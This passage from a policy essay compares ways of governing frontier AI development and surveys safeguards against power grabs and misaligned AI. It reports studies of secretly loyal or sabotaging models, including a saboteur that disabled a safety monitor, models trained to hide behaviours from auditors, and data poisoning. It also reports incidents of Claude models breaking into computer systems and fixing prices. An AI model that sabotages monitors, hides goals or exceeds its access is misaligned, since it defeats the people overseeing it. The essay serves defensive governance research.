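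The tenfold rule limits the leader's power well, but it doesn't guarantee the leader enough time for careful testing. Suppose a leader with a tenfold lead stops for six months of tests while its rivals keep improving at the usual rate. If AI improves tenfold a year, the leader will still be about three times ahead when it resumes, but at tenfold a month, its rivals will catch up after one month. The faster AI improves, the more the rule needs to be paired with a general limit on training.

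Licensing could also discourage rivals from training their own models. If a frontier training run costs $10 billion and costs rise in proportion to effective compute, matching the licensed model would cost $1 billion, and few companies would pay that if a license cost much less. This would avoid some wasteful duplication. But companies that only adapted the leader's models might lose the ability to train their own, and the industry would gradually move toward the pretraining-only project without anyone having chosen it.

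The duty to sell access is easier to evade than the duty to license weights. A leader selling access would run the models on its own computers, so it could watch its customers, give them worse answers or cut them off overnight. It couldn't take back weights that rivals had already copied, so licensing would leave them with something useful even if the leader later broke the law. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the leader's advantage would rise from 10 to about 18 times in the three months after it stopped complying, which would give the government time to act. At tenfold growth a month, it would rise to 10,000 times over the same period.

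Both duties have to cover models that the leader uses only internally, because a company could otherwise avoid them by never releasing its best models. Inspectors would need to know about every large training run. The government would also have to resist its own security agencies, which might object to storing the weights of powerful models in more places.

### Spreading shares around the world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people and governments around the world be able to buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. There would be one or more of these companies, operating under the laws of a host government, probably the United States. Bostrom considers this more practical than a Manhattan Project, a CERN or an Intelsat for AI, partly because it is close to today's arrangements, so his proposal is also an argument against nationalization.

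Bostrom's detailed example has a single company, AGI Corp. Governments could subsidize it and restrict its competitors' access to chips, and the United States could waive antitrust law so that AGI Corp could buy those competitors. The central part of this version is a private monopoly. Bostrom also allows a version with several companies and takes no position on which is better, so the proposal leaves open how much companies would race each other. The host government could stop the development of more advanced models until they met its safety standards.

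The case for spreading shares is partly about fairness. Bostrom compares distributions with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's stocks. If Americans, who are about 4.2 percent of the world's people, shared a national project equally and nobody else had a stake, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96, so ownership of the project would be less equal than ownership of stocks.

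But a company's profits and control over it can be divided very differently. Bostrom suggests that AGI Corp could have classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. He offers these figures only as an illustration and would ideally spread both profits and votes widely. The table combines his figures with an invented division of the shares.

| Class | Share of profits | Votes per share | Share of votes |
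|---|---|---|---|
| A, open to everyone | 90% | 1 | 7.6% |
| B, for citizens of countries that accept an AI safety framework | 9% | 10 | 7.6% |
| C, for founders and other key parties | 1% | 1,000 | 84.7% |

Holders of 1 percent of this company could outvote everyone else. Bostrom would let any single foreign country, including a strategic rival, own perhaps 20 percent. If China bought that much in class A shares, it would get a fifth of the profits and 1.7 percent of the votes. Its share of the profits would still be a much larger guaranteed income than MacAskill's joint project offers China, and it might make Beijing a little less eager to race. Bostrom accepts that China could build its own AGI anyway, for fear that Washington would restrict sales of the American one.

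Even equal votes would not give shareholders much control in a crisis. A shareholder who thinks the chief executive is planning a coup can vote for new directors or sue. These remedies work only if managers obey the board and the police enforce court orders, and AI loyal to the chief executive could prevent both.

Spreading control means giving other people something they can physically withhold, such as a piece of an encryption key, or the power to shut down a data center. Under Bostrom's proposal, AGI Corp could put many of its data centers abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort, and a group of parties might be able to disable its hardware remotely. But these measures would work just as well if Americans owned all of the company's shares.

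The shares would give pension funds, foreign governments and rich investors a motive to defend the company's property rights while the courts still worked, because they would all lose money if someone seized it. This could help against a slow, visible power grab, which needs the cooperation of many such people.

Investors would have less reason to support a safety halt. If they discount future profits at 10 percent a year, delaying all profits by a year lowers the company's value by about 9 percent. If a rival overtakes the company during the halt, the company could lose nearly all its value. Investors would therefore probably be much more willing to accept a halt that applied to every company.

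The host government would also have to promise not to nationalize the company or tax away its profits, but it would keep the power to shut down dangerous work. A president could misuse that power without owning any shares, for example by threatening to block every new model until the company cooperated. The proposal protects investors from expropriation better than it protects everyone else from a company and a government that work together.

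### Limits that rivals share

In the fifth design, rival companies keep building their own models but agree not to exceed certain capability levels until they can show that doing so is safe. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such limits for superintelligence. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over its future. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

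Altman and Brockman argue that the limits must apply to every lab because careful labs would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost." If the limits held, they would reduce racing at the most dangerous levels without putting anyone in charge of the other companies, so they should add very little to the risk of tyranny.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To calculate log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, researchers take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, average these over a long text and reverse the sign, so better models have lower scores. If a model always gave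 the right token a probability of one-half, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 (using natural logarithms) and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were guessing coin tosses.

Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He would like developers to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They may not have long to agree. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the current rate, OpenAI would cross the range Pachocki is worried about in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate.

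#### What perplexity misses

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea of shared limits and published Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes these drawbacks in detail.

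First, loss doesn't measure progress from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though Anthropic scored its overall capability at 137, compared with 149 for o3.

Second, a company could raise its model's loss on purpose without making the model much less useful. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. A single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, but the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but some other changes could have innocent explanations, such as a new training objective or a different way of dividing text into tokens.

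Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more RL, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

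The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, the average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60, so the second model looks much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would fix this, and Barak and others replied that such adjustments were easy. But a company has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts, and that is another reason to agree with Karpf that the industry shouldn't set its own pace.

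A perplexity limit could still be useful. Larsen and colleagues think pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but they would welcome the limit as a first standard that others could improve, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They would prefer to limit research on better pretraining methods as well, to keep the overhang small.

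#### Who would enforce them

OpenAI has not named that third party. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Kaplan's reply improves the measurements but doesn't identify an enforcer either.

Part of the checking could start soon, because Anthropic has promised to let in outside evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they would verify safety practices, report incidents and track how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Evaluators like these could discover that a company had crossed a limit, but they couldn't force the company to stop.

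If breaking the limit is worth $10 billion to a company and inspectors have a 50 percent chance of noticing, a fine has to exceed $20 billion to make cheating unprofitable. If they have a 10 percent chance, it has to exceed $100 billion. If breaking the limit would give the company a decisive strategic advantage, no fine would be enough, because the company might never have to pay it, so someone would have to be able to stop the training run.

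Without an outside enforcer, the main penalty for breaking the limit is that rivals would abandon it too. That may deter a company with close competitors, but imposing the penalty would end the agreement for everyone. The threat also wouldn't deter a company that expected to be too far ahead to catch by the time the others found out.

Governments have begun to discuss common rules, though not a common limit. Altman asked the UN Security Council in September for shared standards on frontier AI. On the day of OpenAI's proposal, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants an agreement at the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the proposed Manchester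 Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover Chinese developers, whom a pact among American companies would leave out. But a country could adopt everything on that list and still let its companies train models of any strength. The US government would also have to agree, and Trump had already ruled out "putting on brakes."

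Agreeing on when to raise a limit may be even harder than agreeing on the first one. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the AI Security Institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. If no lab can produce such proof, an honest judge would keep the first limit in place for a long time, while the companies accumulated unused methods and grew more impatient.

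### What stops the central part from breaking the rules?

Forethought's hardest question about a merged project was what would stop it from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. The same question is a useful test for mixed designs.

| Design | Who holds central power | What could stop them from breaking the rules | When that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining-only project | The project's leaders, who get the best AI first | Outside monitors and the courts | The project's AI outmatches its monitors |
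| Central approval | A body that has no AI of its own | Courts, legislators and several independent developers | A president controls both the body and a favored company |
| Duties on the leader | The leading company | The government, and rivals that hold licensed weights | The leader stops sharing during very rapid progress |
| Open Global Investment | The company and its host government | Courts, investors and countries that host data centers | The company and the host government work together |
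| Shared limits | Nobody yet | Rivals can abandon the agreement | One company no longer fears its rivals |

The pretraining-only project does worst, because its checks depend on people with weaker AI noticing what people with stronger AI are doing. The companies that sell its models couldn't stay in business without its next model, so they might hesitate to accuse it of wrongdoing.

Central approval does better because a licensing office that abused its power would still need somebody else's AI to impose its will, and several developers could refuse. This check is only as strong as the developers' independence from the government, which events in 2026 have shown to be limited. Requiring developers to license their weights would strengthen the check, because a company that got an unfair early approval would soon have to share the results. The two rules also complement each other, since the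 limit gives everyone time for safety work and weight licensing keeps any one company from getting far ahead once the limit rises.

Open Global Investment depends heavily on courts, so it is most useful in the early stages of a power grab. Its foreign data centers might still matter later if they held enough of the company's computing power.

Shared limits avoid the danger of favoritism only because they have no central authority, which also means nobody can stop a company that breaks them. If governments supplied an enforcer, the arrangement would turn into central approval and the danger would return. Companies are more likely to accept an enforcer while they are closely matched, because a company with a clear lead would have more to lose.

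## Safeguards that lower both risks

Every way of organizing AI development leaves some people, and increasingly some AI systems, with unusual access to the most capable models. An executive planning to seize power and a misaligned AI planning to take over would both want to secretly change the next model and to use the current one without oversight. Safeguards that stop both restrict the people in charge as well as the AI, and they are useful whether a country has one developer or ten.

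*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists foreign states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI agents as possible culprits behind a secret change to a model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) starts from a similar list. A company that keeps tamper-proof records of its training data doesn't need to know in advance which culprit it faces. Monitoring has the same advantage, since a system that blocks an attempt to delete security logs works whether the AI or its boss is behind the attempt.

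Companies don't always look for both dangers, though. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) left out threats in which deliberate harm by people plays a central role.

### Audits for hidden goals

An alignment audit is a search for goals that a model doesn't reveal. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to audit it without telling them how it had been trained (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Three teams, which had the model's weights and training data, found the hidden goal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the team that failed could only query the model, which is all that most outside auditors can do.

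Anthropic's own audit did well against models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur changed it to look for nothing. A human auditor working with an automated one classified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone caught only one saboteur, because its summary averaged away the incriminating examples among about 2,100 transcripts.

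Models trained to conceal their behavior are much harder to catch. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. It succeeded 36 percent of the time with ordinary chat access and 58 percent with the best additional tool. On the hardest group of models, its average success rate was 22 percent, and no tool did much better than chat alone.

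The experiment closest to a coup scenario had the most worrying result. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, made small models secretly loyal to one politician. When a user held extreme views that could help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, for example through political violence. They did so in about 70 percent of the conversations designed to trigger this behavior and almost never in others. Auditors tried five standard questioning techniques, and none exposed the loyalty unless the auditors knew which politician to ask about. Knowing what kind of conversation triggered the behavior wasn't enough. Even when auditors knew the politician, no technique worked more than 17 percent of the time.

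Testing every possibility would take an auditor 100,000 trials if there were 100 possible beneficiaries, 50 possible triggers and 20 trials of each combination. Lamerton and Roger had more success checking the training data. When about 3 percent of it was poisoned, an AI monitor gave its highest concern rating to three of 100 sampled conversations, one of which was poisoned. One such discovery is enough to start an investigation, but the samples were small, and a more skilled attacker might use data that looks innocent.

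*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) argues that a secret loyalty has to benefit someone in particular, so auditors can start with the few people who had both the motive and the access to create it. This approach would not help them find a misaligned AI whose goals benefit nobody.

Success rates like these weaken the case for relying on rival developers to inspect one another. In the earlier illustration, four independent developers each had a 50 percent chance of detecting a secret loyalty, so all four would miss it only about 6 percent of the time. If each had a 22 percent chance, all four would miss it 37 percent of the time. Stronger investigators should do better than the small 2025 model used in AuditBench, but stronger models may also be better at hiding.

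Tests have already missed real misalignment. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 tasks that it could cheat at. In simulations, the model attacked outside companies to steal an answer key, yet it looked aligned in tests with no obvious score to win. Anthropic also says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found in four incidents where Claude models broke into real computer systems. A clean audit is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe, although a failed one is strong evidence that something is wrong.

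Who does the auditing also matters. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that every US government body now able to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch. Those bodies have good reason to check models for loyalty to China or to a company, but much less reason to check for loyalty to the president. The foundation wants Congress to create its own evaluator, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office.

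### AI that obeys the law

Developers write a document, often called a model spec or constitution, that describes how a model should behave, and they train the model to follow it. Forethought recommends that these documents require AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Because creating a secret loyalty may be legal, AI that does research also needs separate rules against inserting secret loyalties or getting around security. These rules would restore some of the protection that soldiers and officials provide when they refuse illegal orders. They would also make an AI less likely to help another AI evade its monitors.

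Anthropic has adopted part of this idea. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But the company can rewrite the document. Forethought wants developers to show the full rules for military and research AI to several outside bodies and publish redacted versions, so that nobody can quietly add an exception.

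Written rules also don't guarantee good behavior. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices during a business test, although it had previously called the practice unethical. Even a model that tried to follow the rules might not recognize that it was helping with a coup, because finding a security flaw is the first step in both repairing a system and attacking it. Forethought therefore recommends that companies also review patterns across many sessions, along with each user's role.

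### Control over changes and unmonitored use

Forethought proposes internal security measures meant to constrain even a company's most senior executives. Several people would have to approve any use of a model without safeguards, and the company would log that use. Different teams would control different stages of development, and more than one person would review all the code. The same rules would limit an AI agent that had a researcher's permissions.

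After training, the company could also make a digital fingerprint of the model, a short string of characters computed from its weights. Changing even one weight produces a different string. If several organizations keep copies of the fingerprint, they can check later that they are looking at the same model. This catches tampering after training, but it wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty inserted earlier, because the fingerprint would have been made from the compromised model.

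Researchers constantly retrain models for ordinary experiments, and any retraining could remove a safeguard. Requiring three signatures for each experiment would badly slow their work. A company could instead let researchers experiment freely on isolated copies and require approval before a changed model does real work, though even an isolated copy could help someone plan a coup.

Approval may also become a formality. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86 percent of the time. If three people were each that easy to persuade and decided independently, all three would choose it 64 percent of the time. The paper suggests measuring this problem by occasionally giving approvers a deliberately bad proposal.

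Security against theft by outsiders is further along than security against tampering. Banerjee and Aarne point to a detailed RAND framework for protecting model weights from theft, but found no equivalent for protecting models from secret changes. A company that keeps its weights secret could still train a compromised model, and very small changes to the training data may be enough to cause this. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes.

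### Disclosure of systems used only inside a company

The most capable AI usually works inside the company that built it before anyone else can use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that before using such a system internally, companies tell cleared employees and relevant government agencies what it can do, how it was tested and what safeguards it has. Forethought would also have companies report who is using the system, for what purpose and with how much compute. A large, unexplained use of compute could be an early sign of either a misaligned AI or an executive's secret project.

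Without such disclosure, outsiders have to rely on the figures companies choose to release. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Pistillo and colleagues report that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50. If an incident produced 5,000 more that needed a human reader, reading them at that rate would take almost two years, although the company could presumably speed up in an emergency.

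Fast detection helps little if the response is slow. In the September incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, the company took two and a half hours to stop the run after a person began reviewing the alarm. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report these delays, along with how many planted flaws get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. US airport security already runs a similar test by adding false images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays.

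### Strong AI for institutions that check power

Courts and legislatures need technical advice that doesn't come only from the company or president they are checking. A judge might have only days to decide whether a president can order a company to change its model. Legislators with access to strong AI could also examine a company's safety claims more closely, which would help prevent an AI takeover as well as tyranny.

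Giving everyone every capability would make misuse easier, so Forethought recommends different rules for different capabilities:

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Political and strategic planning | Usually everyone, and at least employees, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, with several parties monitoring them |
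| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Weapons development | Very few users, overseen by several government bodies |

Congressional offices mostly use the same commercial products as the public, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. They therefore have no guaranteed access to whatever a company keeps for itself. But if the commercial models have a secret loyalty, wider access without independent audits could spread its influence into the offices that are supposed to notice it.

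### When safeguards conflict

**Secrecy and oversight.** Protecting a model from theft usually means letting fewer people see the model, its training data and its usage records, so fewer people could notice an executive abusing it. Forethought proposes publishing what is safe to publish and showing the rest to a mixed group that includes many employees, independent auditors and legislators from every major party. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help when official channels fail. Outsiders can also safely keep a model's fingerprint, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.

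Anthropic has tried a version of this with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. For METR's investigation of the four break-ins, Anthropic agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and let employees share confidential information. But when METR separately assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, most of the decisive evidence was redacted from the published version, according to Pistillo and colleagues. A planned check of how much compute the company used for safety was also dropped partway through. Outside access that depends on the company's consent may be most limited when the findings are most important.

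**Refusal and correction.** A developer can let an AI refuse tasks but forbid it to resist shutdown or retraining. The AI can then refuse to help a tyrant and still accept correction. Anthropic's constitution takes roughly this approach. A would-be tyrant could still retrain the AI to obey, so the developer also has to ensure that no one person can order retraining.

Those approvals could delay the repair of a misaligned model. To limit that danger, a company could let any one of several people shut a model down, but require most of them to agree before anyone changed its goals or restarted it. A malicious shutdown would do harm, but it would be much easier to reverse than a coup or a takeover.

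Forethought also suggests that AI should alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. A misaligned AI could use these alerts to discredit the people supervising it. This risk would be smaller, though still present, if the AI could only send the relevant records to a few named investigators, who would then decide what to do.

**Auditing and tampering.** Tools that reveal a hidden goal can also help someone hide it. Sheshadri and colleagues made their models harder to audit by collecting prompts that got the models to confess, then training them not to answer those prompts honestly. A plotter who had the auditors' tests could do the same, so auditors should share their general methods but keep some tests secret.

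The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a government evaluator can also use its access to shape a model. A company that depends on the government for contracts and export licenses may change its AI to please the evaluator, even without being ordered to. Having evaluators answer to different branches of government would make this harder, as would letting them examine models but not alter them.

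### What exists and what is still on paper

By late 2026, companies and governments had adopted parts of most of these safeguards, but rarely the parts that would restrain a determined leader.

| Safeguard | In use | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Anthropic's pre-release audits, and outside investigations by agreement | A federal evaluator that answers to Congress |
| Law-following AI | Rules that companies write for their own models | Binding rules for government and military AI against serving one leader |
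| Disclosure | State safety and transparency laws, plus voluntary figures on internal AI | Standard reports on how much research and review a company leaves to AI |
| Shared authorization | People still make the major decisions on training and release | A published list of decisions that no AI or single executive may make |
| Security | AI monitoring of most internal agents | A tested standard that holds against senior executives |
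| Access for other institutions | Commercial products | Guaranteed access to the strongest internal models |

California's SB 53 goes further than most laws in covering AI that developers use internally. It requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, and protects some employees who report dangers. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require safety frameworks nationwide. That bill and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would also give cabinet secretaries emergency powers over AI. These powers could stop a runaway system, but they would give a president another way to threaten companies, so they too would need limits and outside review.

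Commercial pressure could weaken these safeguards even if no one is planning a coup. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, so each approval the company removes speeds up its work. A national project racing China could cut approvals for the same reason, and it might have enough influence to get an exemption from the law.

A leader who wanted to seize power would have a stronger motive to remove safeguards, and Forethought accepts that many of them could be removed. It expects removal to be harder if the safeguards impose little burden, have been in place for some time and have clear justifications. Safeguards might also keep a leader from seeing an opportunity to seize power. Powerful people who don't know who will control the strongest AI also have reason to support safeguards now.

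Anthropic's dropped promise to pause shows that a commitment may be worth little when only the company can enforce it. A safeguard is more likely to last if someone outside the company controls part of it, such as an auditor with its own budget or a government whose contract the company can't rewrite alone. Such safeguards need to be in place before AI can do the work of the engineers, officials and soldiers who might refuse to help remove these safeguards.
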